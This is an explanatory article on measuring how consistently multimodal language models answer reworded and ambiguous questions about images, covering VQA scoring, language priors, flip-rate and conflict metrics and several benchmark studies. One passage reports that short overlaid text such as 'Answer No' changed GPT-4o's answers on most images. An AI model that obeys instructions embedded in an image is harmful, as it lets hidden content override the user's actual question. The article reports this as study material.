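# How consistently multimodal language models answer reworded and underspecified questions about images

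## Visual question answering and what one score per question hides

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about an image. For example, given a photograph of two red buses and one blue one, a system asked "Are there two red buses?" should answer "yes". Blind people use VQA services to find out what is on a label or in a room. Researchers have used the task for more than a decade to measure how well software connects language with pictures. Most of the systems they test today are multimodal models, which are language models that accept images as well as text. Many papers call them vision-language models, or VLMs.

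Bernardi and Pezzelle (2021), in *Linguistic issues behind visual question answering*, trace the idea of visual question answering to a program that Terry Winograd described in 1972, which answered typed questions about boxes and pyramids on a table. The program had no vision and received a ready-made description of the scene, but Winograd expected it to ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous.

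The modern version of the task does not include that expectation. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, paid online workers to write questions about photographs that would stump a "smart robot", and paid other workers to answer them in a brief phrase. The dataset has about 614,000 questions on 204,721 photographs, with ten answers to each. Nearly 90% of the answers are a single word. A system taking the test had to give a similarly brief answer to every question.

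### From an image to an answer

A multimodal model starts with a vision encoder, a network that turns the photograph into a series of numerical vectors. A second component converts those vectors into the form in which the language model represents words. The converted vectors, called visual tokens, join the tokens of the question in one sequence. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, give this as the common design. From that point the model works like any other language model: it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of the next token $y_t$ is

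$$p(y_t \mid I, x, y_{<t}),$$

where $I$ is the image, $x$ is the question and $y_{<t}$ is whatever the model has written so far. The exact wording of $x$ is part of the input. Nothing in the design guarantees that two wordings with the same meaning will lead to the same probabilities.

Three settings affect a model's answer. Sampling temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At zero it always takes the most probable token, and at higher values it draws at random from a flatter distribution, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Chain-of-thought prompting instructs the model to write out its reasoning step by step before answering. Thinking mode is a setting, or a separately trained version of a model, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning by default before its final answer. The extra reasoning does not always help. On *VTC-Bench*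 (2026), a test of multi-step image tasks, the ordinary version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 32.8% and the thinking version scored 32.9%.

Question format also affects accuracy. Random guessing gets about half of yes/no questions right. On a multiple-choice question, the model only has to recognize the best option, and the other options can serve as hints. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people and 20 models the same 192 questions twice, once with two options and once with the original two to five. The longer lists cut human accuracy by 16 to 21 points, depending on how people viewed the image, and model accuracy by 18 to 26 points.

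An open question makes the model write its own answer, which then has to be checked against the answer key. Simple string comparison is harsh. *Visual question answering* (2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of a system that gets no credit for answering "dog" when the key has "dogs". Many evaluations now use another language model as the grader. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), which presents a small model for phones and similar devices, does so because exact matching confuses whether a model read the image correctly with whether it formatted the answer as expected. It reports the same ranking of models after regrading with three different judges.

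### Scoring against ten people

Agrawal and colleagues had ten human answers per question and needed one number. Their VQA score is

$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\, 1\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of annotators who gave exactly the answer that the system gave, after some tidying of capitals, punctuation, articles and numerals. Three matching annotators are enough for full marks.

Suppose ten people look at the three buses and answer "What color is the bus?" Six write "red", three write "blue" and one writes "red and blue". A system that answers "red" scores 1. So does a system that answers "blue". "Red and blue" scores 1/3, and "two are red and one is blue", the most informative answer available, scores 0. (The official calculation averages over the ten ways of leaving out one annotator, which lowers "blue" to 0.9 and "red and blue" to 0.3.)

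This also happens with real data. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), an early survey, points to questions in the 2015 dataset on which "yes" and "no" both get the maximum score. Under this rule, a system that answers "yes" to every yes/no question scores 71%, well above the roughly 50% one would want.

It would be convenient if disagreement among annotators were just carelessness, because then a lenient score would be a sensible way to average it out. Mostly it isn't. People agreed well on yes/no questions in the 2015 data, where their answers scored 95.8% against one another's, but only 72.7% on questions that called for neither yes/no nor a number. Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019), in *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, took 44,955 questions whose ten answers were not all identical and asked five workers per question to pick the causes from a list of nine. Several causes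 could apply at once. Counting a cause whenever at least two workers chose it, they found:

- ambiguity, meaning more than one valid reading of the question and image together, in 81.3% of cases
- different levels of detail, such as "plane" and "Boeing", in 72.9%
- synonyms, such as "round" and "circular", in 68.3%
- spam, meaning an inadequate answer to a simple question, in about 1.1%

The remaining causes were blurry images, answers not visible in the image, invalid questions, questions that need expertise or a lot of effort, and matters of opinion.

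The first figure is probably too high as a count of ambiguous questions. *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2022) re-examined these labels and found that many of the "ambiguous" examples had a clear question but an image that was unclear or lacked the needed evidence. The paper reserves "ambiguous" for cases in which annotators are in effect answering different questions. The bus example is such a case, because the people who wrote "red" and the people who wrote "blue" saw the photograph equally well but had different buses in mind.

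### Right answers without the image

A system can also answer correctly without using the image. It may rely on a language prior, which is a tendency to answer from the wording of the question and general knowledge. For example, a system that answers "yellow" when asked the color of a banana will usually be right, even if it hasn't seen the image. In the 2015 experiments, a network that received only the question scored 50.4% on open answers, and adding the image raised the score to 57.8%.

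Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, documented how strong the patterns were. "Tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is". For questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading the rest scored 87%. "Yes" was so often correct partly because workers wrote the questions while looking at the photograph, and people seldom ask whether a picture contains a clock tower unless it does.

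Their remedy was a second dataset, VQA v2. For each question, they showed a worker 24 photographs similar to the original and asked for one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten new people then answered the question about the new photograph. The aim was to pair each question with two similar images that had different answers, so that a system that ignored the image would get at least one wrong. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of questions, and in about 9% of the pairs the new majority answer was the same as the old one. The best system they tested, which had won that year's VQA competition, fell from 60.4% on the old data to 54.2% on the new. Training on the full balanced dataset raised its score to 59.1%, though that set was also about twice as large.

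*NaturalBench* (2024) applies the same idea more strictly, with two images and two questions whose answers alternate. Its builders searched captioned photographs for pairs that image-matching software confused, had ChatGPT write questions that separate the two captions, and kept a question only if two people agreed on the answers. With the buses, one group could look like this:

| | Photo A: two red buses, one blue | Photo B: two blue buses, one red |
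|---|---|---|
| "Are there two red buses?" | yes | no |
| "Are there two blue buses?" | no | yes |

A model that ignores the images answers a question the same way for both, so it gets half the answers right but never both answers to the same question. The benchmark therefore reports four accuracies: for single cells (one question on one image), for rows (the same question on both images), for columns (both questions on one image) and for whole groups of four. Random guessing would score 50%, 25%, 25% and 6.3%, respectively.

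| | Single cells right | All four right | All four, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 68.9% | 14.8% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 55.1% | 55.0% |
| People | 97.5% | 92.1% | 90.4% |

The last column is the first raised to the fourth power. It shows that much of the fall from 86% to 55% is arithmetic, because a model must answer all four questions correctly to get a group right. A group score below the calculated figure points to a language prior, because repeating an answer across images produces that shortfall. The shortfall is large for LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, smaller for GPT-4o and absent for o3. However, some groups are harder than others, which alone pushes real scores above the calculated ones, so o3 may still sometimes repeat answers across images.

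A further experiment in *NaturalBench* shifted the cut-off between the probabilities of the two candidate answers separately for each group, so that the model had to give each answer twice. GPT-4o's group score rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. In many of the failed groups, then, the image had moved the probabilities in the right direction, but not far enough to overcome a general preference for one answer. The adjustment can't correct this preference in ordinary use, because a user with one photograph and one question has no group to adjust against.

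One can test how much current models rely on priors by deleting the visual tokens and running the same network on the question alone. *BTS* (2026) uses the resulting probabilities as its estimate of the language prior. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) ran a no-image test on six open models, using open questions from 21 existing benchmarks. Accuracy dropped from between 40% and 69% with the image to between 5% and 9% without it. However, failing without an image does not show that a model uses the image carefully when it has one. Lan and colleagues also found accuracy near chance with no image, on yes/no questions about whether an object was present. When they edited the photographs to replace that object with an unrelated one, six open models still said the original object was there in 27% to 63% of cases, apparently inferring it from the rest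 of the scene.

Results vary among proprietary models. *CDH-Bench* (2026) pairs ordinary images with images that contradict common sense. On its yes/no questions, GPT-5.4 scored 93.3% on the ordinary images and 63.7% on the odd ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.7% and 90.3%.

### Two failures on one photograph

VQA v2 and *NaturalBench* keep the question fixed and change the image. One can also keep the photograph of the three buses and change the question.

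A model may answer "yes" to "Are there two red buses?" and "no" to "Does the image show two red buses?", even though the questions mean the same thing. If "yes" is correct, the model gets full marks on a benchmark with only the first wording and zero on one with only the second. Averaging over both wordings gives 50%, but a model that gets both wordings of this question wrong and both wordings of another question right would also score 50%. That second model is perfectly consistent, in the sense that its answers agree wherever the questions' meanings require it. A model that samples its answers may also switch from "yes" to "no" when the wording hasn't changed, so to attribute a change to the wording, a tester has to set the temperature to zero or ask each version several times.

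Suppose someone asks the same model "What color is the bus?" and it answers "Red." Rewording the question won't expose a problem, because the model may well say "red" every time. But the photograph shows three buses, and the question doesn't specify which one. The answer doesn't indicate that there was a choice. If the person asking can't see the photograph and means the blue bus, the answer is wrong and they have no way to tell. A better reply would describe all three buses or ask which one they meant. Under the 2015 score, with the ten annotators imagined above, either of those replies gets zero and "red" gets full marks.

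## What consistency means and how it is measured

A model is consistent if its answers agree wherever the meanings of the questions require it, whether or not the answers are right. *MM-R³* (Chou, Chandhok and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines consistency as the ability to give equivalent responses to equivalent inputs. Checking for agreement doesn't require an answer key, so it also works on unlabelled images. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (2026), for example, uses a logical form of consistency to rank models on new tasks.

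### Wrong answers, damaged images and chance

A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*, briefly retrained models on each test item so that their answers to several variants of the item would agree. On photographs redrawn in different artistic styles, this raised the consistency of the open model Qwen2-VL from 61.7% to 99.1%, but its accuracy only from 21.1% to 22.6%.

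Robustness to damaged images is separate from consistency. A model has less evidence after a photograph is blurred, so its answers before and after need not conflict. People's answers change too. In *CARETS*, Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan (2022) blurred, masked or cropped away the background of photographs but left the objects that the question was about. The majority answer of five people was the same for the original and altered photographs in 89.0% of cases, compared with 96.6% when only the wording of the question changed.

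A model's answer can change even when a change to the image removes nothing that matters. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a photograph showed two monarch butterflies. Its answer was "yes" for the original image but "no" after they shifted it two pixels to the left. Rewording the question also changed the answer to "no". Stability under small image changes was only partly related to stability under rewording, with a correlation of 0.26.

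Random sampling can also change an answer, so as a control Chou and colleagues sent each model the identical image and question four times. GPT-4o's answers matched 85.4% of the time when the question was identical and 60.9% when it was reworded. Rewording therefore accounts for only part of the 39% of mismatches, since about 15% of answers fail to match even without it. LLaVA-1.5, run at temperature zero, gave matching answers 100% of the time for identical questions and 48.5% for reworded ones.

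### Three demands

Consistency tests make three different demands on a model:

- **The same answer to equivalent questions.** "Are there two red buses?" and "Does the image show two red buses?" must get the same answer.
- **No contradiction among related questions.** A model that says there are two red buses can't also say that there is no red bus.
- **A changed answer when the meaning changes.** "Is there a red bus?" and "Are there no red buses?" must get opposite answers.

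For related questions, Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman (2023), in *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency*, turn each question and answer into a statement. "What is the color of the horse?" with the answer "white" becomes "the horse is white", which implies that the horse isn't brown. A model is inconsistent if it accepts the first statement and rejects the second. It can reject the first and accept the second without contradiction, because the horse may be neither white nor brown. Earlier work had counted an inconsistency only when the model got a main question right and a supporting question wrong. Tascon-Morales and colleagues drop that condition, so two wrong answers can also count as inconsistent. They treat two statements as equivalent when each implies the other.

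Under this definition, a model that never accepts the first statement can never break the implication, however bad its answers are. It therefore helps to know how often a model accepted the first statement, as well as how often it then contradicted itself.

*CARETS* scores pairs of questions by the share with matching answers when the meaning stays the same, and by the share with different answers when the meaning changes. The second measure catches models that repeat the same answer even when the question's meaning changes. LXMERT, a model from before the current generation, gave matching answers to 83.8% of reworded pairs, but different answers to only 28.1% of pairs in which the second question negated the first. People scored 96.6% and about 89%, respectively.

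A tester can also keep the question and change the image. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked a question about one patient's chest X-ray, repeated the question with another patient's, and counted how often the answer changed. This rate has no ideal value, since both patients may be free of the disease.

### Counting changed answers

Suppose a tester has $N$ questions. Let $P(q)$ be the set of rewordings of question $q$, let $M(q)$ be the model's answer to the original and let $M(p)$ be its answer to a rewording $p$. The expression $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The flip rate per rewording is the share of rewordings that change the answer:

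$$F_{\text{rewording}} = \frac{\sum_q \sum_{p \in P(q)} \mathbf{1}[M(p) \neq M(q)]}{\sum_q |P(q)|}$$

The flip rate per question is the share of questions for which at least one rewording changes it:

$$F_{\text{question}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_q \mathbf{1}[\text{some } p \in P(q) \text{ has } M(p) \neq M(q)]$$

These measures can differ widely. If each rewording changes the answer with probability $f$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ rewordings changes it is $1 - (1-f)^n$. When $f$ is 5%, this chance is 14% for three rewordings and 40% for ten, even though the model is equally consistent in both cases.

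In practice, flips aren't independent. Rosenfeld and colleagues made 27 small alterations to each image in *NaturalBench* and ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all of them. About 7% of the alterations flipped the answer, and 36% of the images had at least one flip. If flips were independent, 86% of the images would have had at least one. The flips are evidently concentrated in a minority of fragile images, so neither rate can be calculated from the other without the individual answers.

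Papers don't always make clear which rate they report. Sadanandan and Behzadan define their flip rate per question, but in the caption of their main results table they call the figures "per-paraphrase". For MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, that table gives 6.7% on X-rays from a Boston hospital. Another table gives 18.2% for the same model and hospital, but covers only the 2,499 questions, out of 3,266, about whether a finding is present. If both figures were per question and used the same data, the overall rate would have to be at least 13.9%.

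Both flip rates also compare each rewording with the original question. If a model answers "no" to the original and "yes" to three rewordings, its flip rate per rewording is 100%. If it instead answers "no" to one rewording and "yes" to the other three wordings, the rate is 33%, even though the answers are still split three to one. Comparing every pair of wordings gives the same result in both cases, because three of the six pairs disagree. On a sample of 500 questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that this pairwise rate had a correlation of 0.94 with their flip rate and ranked the models in the same order.

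Answer entropy also does without a reference wording. If $p_a$ is the share of wordings to which the model gives answer $a$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a.$$

Four identical answers have an entropy of 0, a three-to-one split has 0.81 and an even split between two answers has 1. Rosenfeld and colleagues call a question stable when its entropy is 0. With ten rewordings per question, 67% of *NaturalBench* questions were stable for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Adding an eleventh rewording could lower that share but not raise it.

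### The algebra of yes/no pairs

Some benchmarks have just two equivalent versions of each question. One of them is *HOB-VL*, a test of complicated yes/no conditions by Wang, Anand and Narang (2026), in *HOB-VL*. The conflict rate is the share of pairs whose two answers disagree, counting only pairs in which both answers are valid. Both-correct accuracy is the share of all pairs in which both answers are right. With $K$ pairs, of which the set $V$ has two valid answers, and with $\hat{y}_{j,1}$ and $\hat{y}_{j,2}$ as the model's answers to pair $j$ and $y_j$ as the right one,

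$$\text{conflict} = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{j \in V} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_{j,1} \neq \hat{y}_{j,2}], \qquad \text{both-correct} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_{j,1} = \hat{y}_{j,2} = y_j].$$

For yes/no questions, these two figures and ordinary accuracy are tied together. Suppose every answer is a valid "yes" or "no". Then each pair has both answers right, both wrong, or one of each. Since there are only two possible answers, a disagreement always means one right and one wrong. Let $B$ be the share of pairs with both right and $C$ the share in conflict. A pair with both right contributes fully to accuracy $A$, and a pair in conflict contributes half, so

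$$A = B + \frac{C}{2}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad B = A - \frac{C}{2}.$$

If $A$ is accuracy and $C$ is the conflict rate, the share of pairs with both answers wrong is $1 - A - C/2$. This share can't be negative, so accuracy limits the conflict rate. A model that is right 95% of the time can conflict on at most 10% of pairs, while a model at 50% accuracy can have any conflict rate from 0 to 100%.

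The table applies the formula to two imaginary models and to GLM-4.6V-FlashX, which Wang and colleagues ran with its thinking mode off and on. They wrote each condition once in logical symbols and once in structured English.

| | Accuracy | Conflict | Both correct | Accuracy minus half of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip (expected) | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Always "yes", half the right answers "yes" | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
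| GLM, thinking off, symbols | 48.6% | 18.9% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| GLM, thinking off, English | 50.4% | 1.7% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| GLM, thinking on, symbols | 63.5% | 36.5% | 45.1% | 45.3% |
| GLM, thinking on, English | 51.2% | 34.4% | 32.6% | 34.0% |

A model that always says "yes" is perfectly consistent across equivalent questions. It also gets both questions in a pair right more often than GLM does with thinking on, although GLM is right on 63.5% of individual questions in the symbolic format. With thinking off, GLM came close to always saying "yes". It gave that answer to 98.6% of the English questions, which explains its low conflict rate of 1.7%.

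A milder tendency to say "yes" also lowers the conflict rate. A model that ignores the question and says "yes" at random with probability $p$ will conflict on $2p(1-p)$ of the pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna said "yes" to 89.1% of the English questions, and random answers at that rate would conflict on 19.4% of the pairs. Its actual conflict rate was 13.7%, with 48.7% accuracy. Most of its apparent consistency could therefore come from its tendency to say "yes".

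In the last two rows the formula doesn't hold exactly, because some outputs were invalid. With thinking on, GLM hit its 4,096-token limit on 536 of the 6,000 English questions. Those outputs count as wrong in accuracy and both-correct accuracy, but the conflict rate excludes their pairs. Wang and colleagues left the temperature at each provider's default, so some conflicts may come from random sampling.

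With more than two options, a model can give two different wrong answers, which adds to the conflict rate without affecting accuracy. Both-correct accuracy is then at least $A - C/2$.

### The consensus score

Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, proposed a score for larger groups of wordings. Take a group of $n$ wordings of the same question and list every subset of size $k$. The consensus score $CS(k)$ is the share of those subsets in which the model answers every wording correctly. If it answers $m$ of the $n$ wordings correctly, then

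$$CS(k) = \binom{m}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ items from $n$. The benchmark score is the average over all groups. For a group of four wordings with three correct answers:

| $k$ | Subsets of size $k$ | Subsets with every answer correct | $CS(k)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

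$CS(1)$ is ordinary accuracy, and for groups of two, $CS(2)$ is both-correct accuracy. How fast the score falls as $k$ rises shows whether the errors are concentrated in some questions or scattered across all of them. Suppose each question has four wordings, and two models each answer 60% of all wordings correctly. If the first model answers all four wordings correctly for 60% of the questions and none for the rest, its $CS(4)$ is 60%. If the second model's correct answers are scattered at random, its $CS(4)$ is about $0.6^4$, or 13%.

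A model that gives the same wrong answer to all four wordings scores 0 at every $k$, so the consensus score measures correctness across rewordings rather than consistency alone. It can also miss changes in a model's answers, because Shah and colleagues count an answer as correct if its VQA score is above zero, which takes only one matching annotator out of ten. In the example of the three buses, "red", "blue" and "red and blue" all count as correct. A model could switch among these answers from one wording to the next and still get a perfect consensus score.

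### Which figures can be compared

Flip rates per rewording and pairwise conflict rates don't go up just because a tester adds rewordings of the same kind, so they can be compared between benchmarks with different numbers of rewordings. The same is true of $CS(k)$ at a fixed $k$. If the wordings come from the same pool, $CS(2)$ has the same expected value with four wordings as with ten. Flip rates per question and shares of stable questions are comparable only when the number of rewordings is the same.

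The answer format also has to match, because random guesses conflict on 50% of yes/no pairs but 75% of pairs with four options. The treatment of unusable answers has to match too. Sadanandan and Behzadan excluded between 3.2% and 8.7% of responses, often because the model hedged with "possibly" or "cannot determine". A user would notice if a model went from "yes" to "cannot determine", but their flip rate doesn't count that change.

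All of these metrics assume that the rewordings mean the same as the original questions. People who checked 300 rewordings for Chou and colleagues judged 93% equivalent to the original. A changed answer may be correct for the other 7%, so a flip rate of a few percent could come entirely from such cases. Sadanandan and Behzadan applied a stricter check, using a language model to discard any rewording whose yes/no answer could differ from the original's on any possible X-ray. A second language model's judgments matched the first's on 91.6% of 500 pairs.

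With so many conditions, it is safest to compare models on the same benchmark and to report accuracy and the share of "yes" answers alongside consistency.

### When the answers are open

It is harder to tell whether two answers are the same when they are open-ended. A model may answer "on the right" and then "right", or "pink" and then "pink and orange and red". Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023), in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, studied 400 answers that people had accepted but exact matching had marked wrong. In 34% of cases the question allowed several good answers, in 28% the answers differed in detail or length, and in 21% they were synonyms. A consistency test based on exact matching would count many such differences as inconsistencies.

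One remedy is to measure text similarity. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and the tester compares the directions of the vectors. In *MM-R³*, two answers count as consistent if their similarity exceeds 0.7. This method handles synonyms well, but it can give a high score to answers that differ in one crucial word, such as "the man on the left" and "the man on the right", or "there is a dog" and "there is no dog". Mañas and colleagues found that similarity scores of this kind agreed with human judgments of correctness even less well than exact matching did.

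In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) found that the similarity between a sentence and its negation was between 0.6 and 1 across a range of embedding models, so a contradiction can easily pass a threshold of 0.7. One model gave a headline about polar bear DNA a similarity of 0.82 to a paraphrase and 0.94 to its negation. Scores can also be too low for answers that are compatible. "Person" and "baseball player" can describe the same figure in a photograph, but their similarity in *MM-R³* is only 0.54.

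Comparing spelling instead of meaning has similar problems. The 2025 method of Chou and colleagues groups answers whose spelling is at least 85% alike. It would group "There are 2 red buses" with "There are 3 red buses", because they differ in one character out of 21 and so are about 95% alike.

The other remedy is to use the kind of language-model grader described earlier, which can also judge whether answers agree with one another. Mañas and colleagues gave such a model the question, the human reference answers, the candidate answer and eight worked examples, and asked for a reason and a rating from 1 to 3. Its ratings matched human judgments better than exact matching or text similarity did. Yes/no questions were difficult for the model and needed their own set of worked examples.

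More recent checks of model judges against people give mixed results. *MemEye* (2026) had GPT-5.2 compare each answer with a reference answer, and it agreed with a human annotator on 69 of 71 items. Grouping answers by meaning without a reference looks harder. For *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), two experts and a judging model each scored 100 lists of five answers for how well the answers agreed. The judge matched the experts' agreed score exactly in 66% of cases and came within one point in 91%. However, the judges were Qwen2.5 models from 2024, and a graded score is harder to match than a yes or no, so the missing reference may explain only part of the gap.

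Judges are also better at ranking systems than at grading individual answers, and consistency metrics depend on the individual grades. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a judge's verdicts correlated with human ones at about 0.6 to 0.8 for individual answers, and more strongly for whole systems. Judges can also accept too many answers, as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both did when *Towards Robust Evaluation of Visual Activity Recognition* (2025) used them to decide whether a verb described an image. The two models' decisions also differed noticeably from each other.

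Even a small error rate in judging matters when the conflict rate being measured is also small. Suppose a judge marks each answer right or wrong and errs at random 2.8% of the time, the rate of disagreement in *MemEye*. If a model gives equivalent answers to two equivalent questions, the judge will mark one right and the other wrong in $2 \times 0.028 \times 0.972$, or 5.4%, of cases, so a perfectly consistent model would appear to have a conflict rate of about 5%.

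## The same question in different words

In 2019, Shah and colleagues ran an early large test of reworded questions on systems that predate the current generation. To build their dataset, VQA-Rephrasings, they took 40,504 questions from VQA v2, one per photograph, and had people write three rewordings of each. The writers saw the original question and its correct answer, and had to reword the question without changing the answer.

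A system called MUTAN scored 59.1% on the original questions and 46.9% on the rewordings. Pythia, a version of which won the 2018 VQA competition, scored 54.2% on the rewordings, compared with 65.8% on the whole VQA v2 validation set. Both systems were trained on VQA v2's training questions, so the original wordings were probably closer to their training data.

The consensus scores show how much the wording mattered. MUTAN gave an acceptable answer to 56.7% of all wordings, but it answered all four wordings acceptably for only 32.8% of questions. That second figure would have been about 10% if its errors had been scattered at random, and 56.7% if the wording had made no difference.

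Shah and colleagues also tried a remedy, cycle-consistency training, in which a system answers a question, writes a new question from its answer and the image, and then has to answer the new question correctly. With this training, Pythia got all four wordings right for 44.3% of questions, up from 39.5%.

### Nine models on the same rewordings

Later studies mostly used language models to write the rewordings. For *MM-R³*, Chou and colleagues took questions of more than ten words from two existing datasets, one about infographics and one about photographs, where the questions require outside knowledge. They had GPT-3.5 reword each question three ways, producing 3,516 rewordings in all, and gave these to nine models with an instruction to answer very briefly.

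In one example, a photograph shows horses with green fabric around their lower legs, and the three questions ask in different ways what the fabric is for. The open model BLIP-2 answered first that it protects the horses from splinters, then that it protects their legs, and finally that it makes their hooves more visible. The last answer is close to the correct one, "to be visible".

In the table, an answer counts as accurate if it contains the reference answer. The two consistency columns give the share of answer pairs that passed the similarity threshold of 0.7, first for the three rewordings and then for one question asked four times.

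| Model | Accuracy on rewordings | Consistency, reworded | Consistency, identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 50.2% | 55.3% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 60.9% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39.4% | 58.3% | 86.8% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 36.3% | 55.3% | 93.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 31.0% | 48.5% | 100% |
| BLIP-3 | 30.9% | 47.7% | 80.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 30.4% | 36.7% | 58.6% |
| MoE-LLaVA | 28.9% | 45.3% | 81.8% |
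| BLIP-2 | 25.1% | 48.2% | 100% |

GPT-4V was the most accurate model but only fourth in consistency, and BLIP-2 was the least accurate but sixth in consistency. Chou and colleagues rightly conclude that a more accurate model isn't necessarily more consistent. Still, the two rankings are fairly similar on this task, with a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean the same order.

The last column affects how some models compare. GPT-4V and Qwen-VL-Chat were both 55.3% consistent on rewordings. But rewording lowered Qwen-VL-Chat's consistency by 38 points and GPT-4V's by only 21, because GPT-4V's answers often varied even when the question was identical. A user would see about the same inconsistency from either model, but most of Qwen-VL-Chat's comes from the wording.

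Sampling temperature also affects the ranking. mPLUG-Owl2 ranked last at a temperature of 0.7. At 0.2, its consistency on rewordings rose to 48.6%, about the same as LLaVA-1.5's at zero. Model size mattered much less. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 49.5%, one percentage point more than the 7-billion version.

### Ten rewordings and eleven languages

Rosenfeld and colleagues turned sampling off, so none of the changes they found come from chance. They had Qwen3-8B, a text-only language model, write ten rewordings of each question. It also translated each question into eleven languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Vietnamese, and added a request to answer in English. Their detailed results are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on *NaturalBench*, whose questions offer two possible answers.

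The model kept its answer under all ten rewordings for 67% of questions and was right on 85% of those, compared with 78.7% overall. Its accuracy on the other third must therefore have been about 66%. Translation had a slightly larger effect, as the model kept its answer in all eleven languages for 61% of questions. It was right on 87% of those.

A stable answer is therefore more likely to be right, but checking for stability would miss many errors. The model was wrong on 15% of the stable questions, and these errors accounted for about 10% of all questions. It was wrong on 21% of questions overall, so nearly half of its wrong answers stayed the same across all ten rewordings.

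Quan, Guinaudeau and Satoh (2026), in *Évaluation de la cohérence des modèles vision-langage*, found a similar pattern on multiple-choice science questions, some of which come with an image. They tested five rewordings of each question on two models trained for that dataset. LLaVA kept its original answer on 87.5% of rewordings, and the smaller MM-CoT on 91.8%. LLaVA was right on 95% of the questions it answered consistently and 57% of the rest.

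A model's confidence only weakly predicts whether rewording a question will change its answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between confidence and stability under rewording, compared with 0.76 between confidence and stability under small image changes.

A separate experiment tested the image changes. One of them shifted the image sideways by up to 16 pixels, with the part pushed off one edge reappearing at the other. Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer on 17% of questions after at least one such shift. On a smaller sample of 560 images, the figures were 19% for GPT-4o and 17% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

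Short texts placed over the image, such as "Answer 'No'", affected GPT-4o much more, changing its answer at least once for 92% of images. But a text like that is an instruction, and following it is a different kind of mistake. The abstract describes GPT-4o and Gemini as failing under harmless rewordings, but all the instability figures for these two models come from image changes.

### Predicting when a larger model is right

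Rosenfeld and colleagues then asked whether the stability of small open models could predict which questions a larger model gets right. For each question, they recorded whether the open models' answers stayed the same after each type of alteration. They used these records to train a linear classifier on three quarters of the questions to predict whether Gemini 2.0 Flash had answered correctly, and tested it on the remaining quarter.

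The classifier could select a set of answers that was 92% correct and contained 40% of all Gemini's correct answers. A set selected by Gemini's own confidence, with the same 92% precision, contained only 21% of the correct answers.

Gemini was right on 82% of questions, so choosing answers at random would give 82% precision. The classifier selects about 36% of the questions, and Gemini's error rate on those is 8%, compared with 18% overall. That could be useful for deciding which answers a person should check. However, the classifier needs dozens of runs of the small models per question and a training set of questions with known answers.

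The result also doesn't show that Gemini is unstable on the same questions as the small models, because the classifier may just have learned which questions are hard. The open models shared little of their instability with one another; for image changes, the correlation between any two ranged from 0.11 to 0.35. Because the classifier used several types of alteration, the experiment doesn't show how well rewording alone would predict correctness.

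### Eight ways to ask about a color

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) found that rewording had less effect. They used images of objects in unusual colors, such as a blue banana, and asked about the color in eight ways, such as "What color is the banana?" and "Identify the color of the banana." For each wording, they checked whether the model gave a higher score to the color in the image or to the object's usual color.

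On three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with 100 images each, the winning color matched the result for the first wording 93.9% of the time. For 81.7% of images, the same color won under all eight wordings. The 81.7% isn't directly comparable with the 67% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because this test used seven rewordings instead of ten and considered only two colors. Its wordings were also short and plain, while a language model asked for ten unique variants has to vary the wording more.

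Larger models weren't always more consistent. Qwen2-VL-72B matched its first result 93% of the time on average, but InternVL2-26B did so only 80% of the time. InternVL2-26B favored the color in the image on only 55% to 57% of images when the question began "Can you tell me" or "Describe", compared with more than 76% for the other wordings. Part of that drop may come from the test, which uses the scores at the first word of the answer. Those two wordings invite a full sentence, so a model might be about to write "Yes" or "The" at that point.

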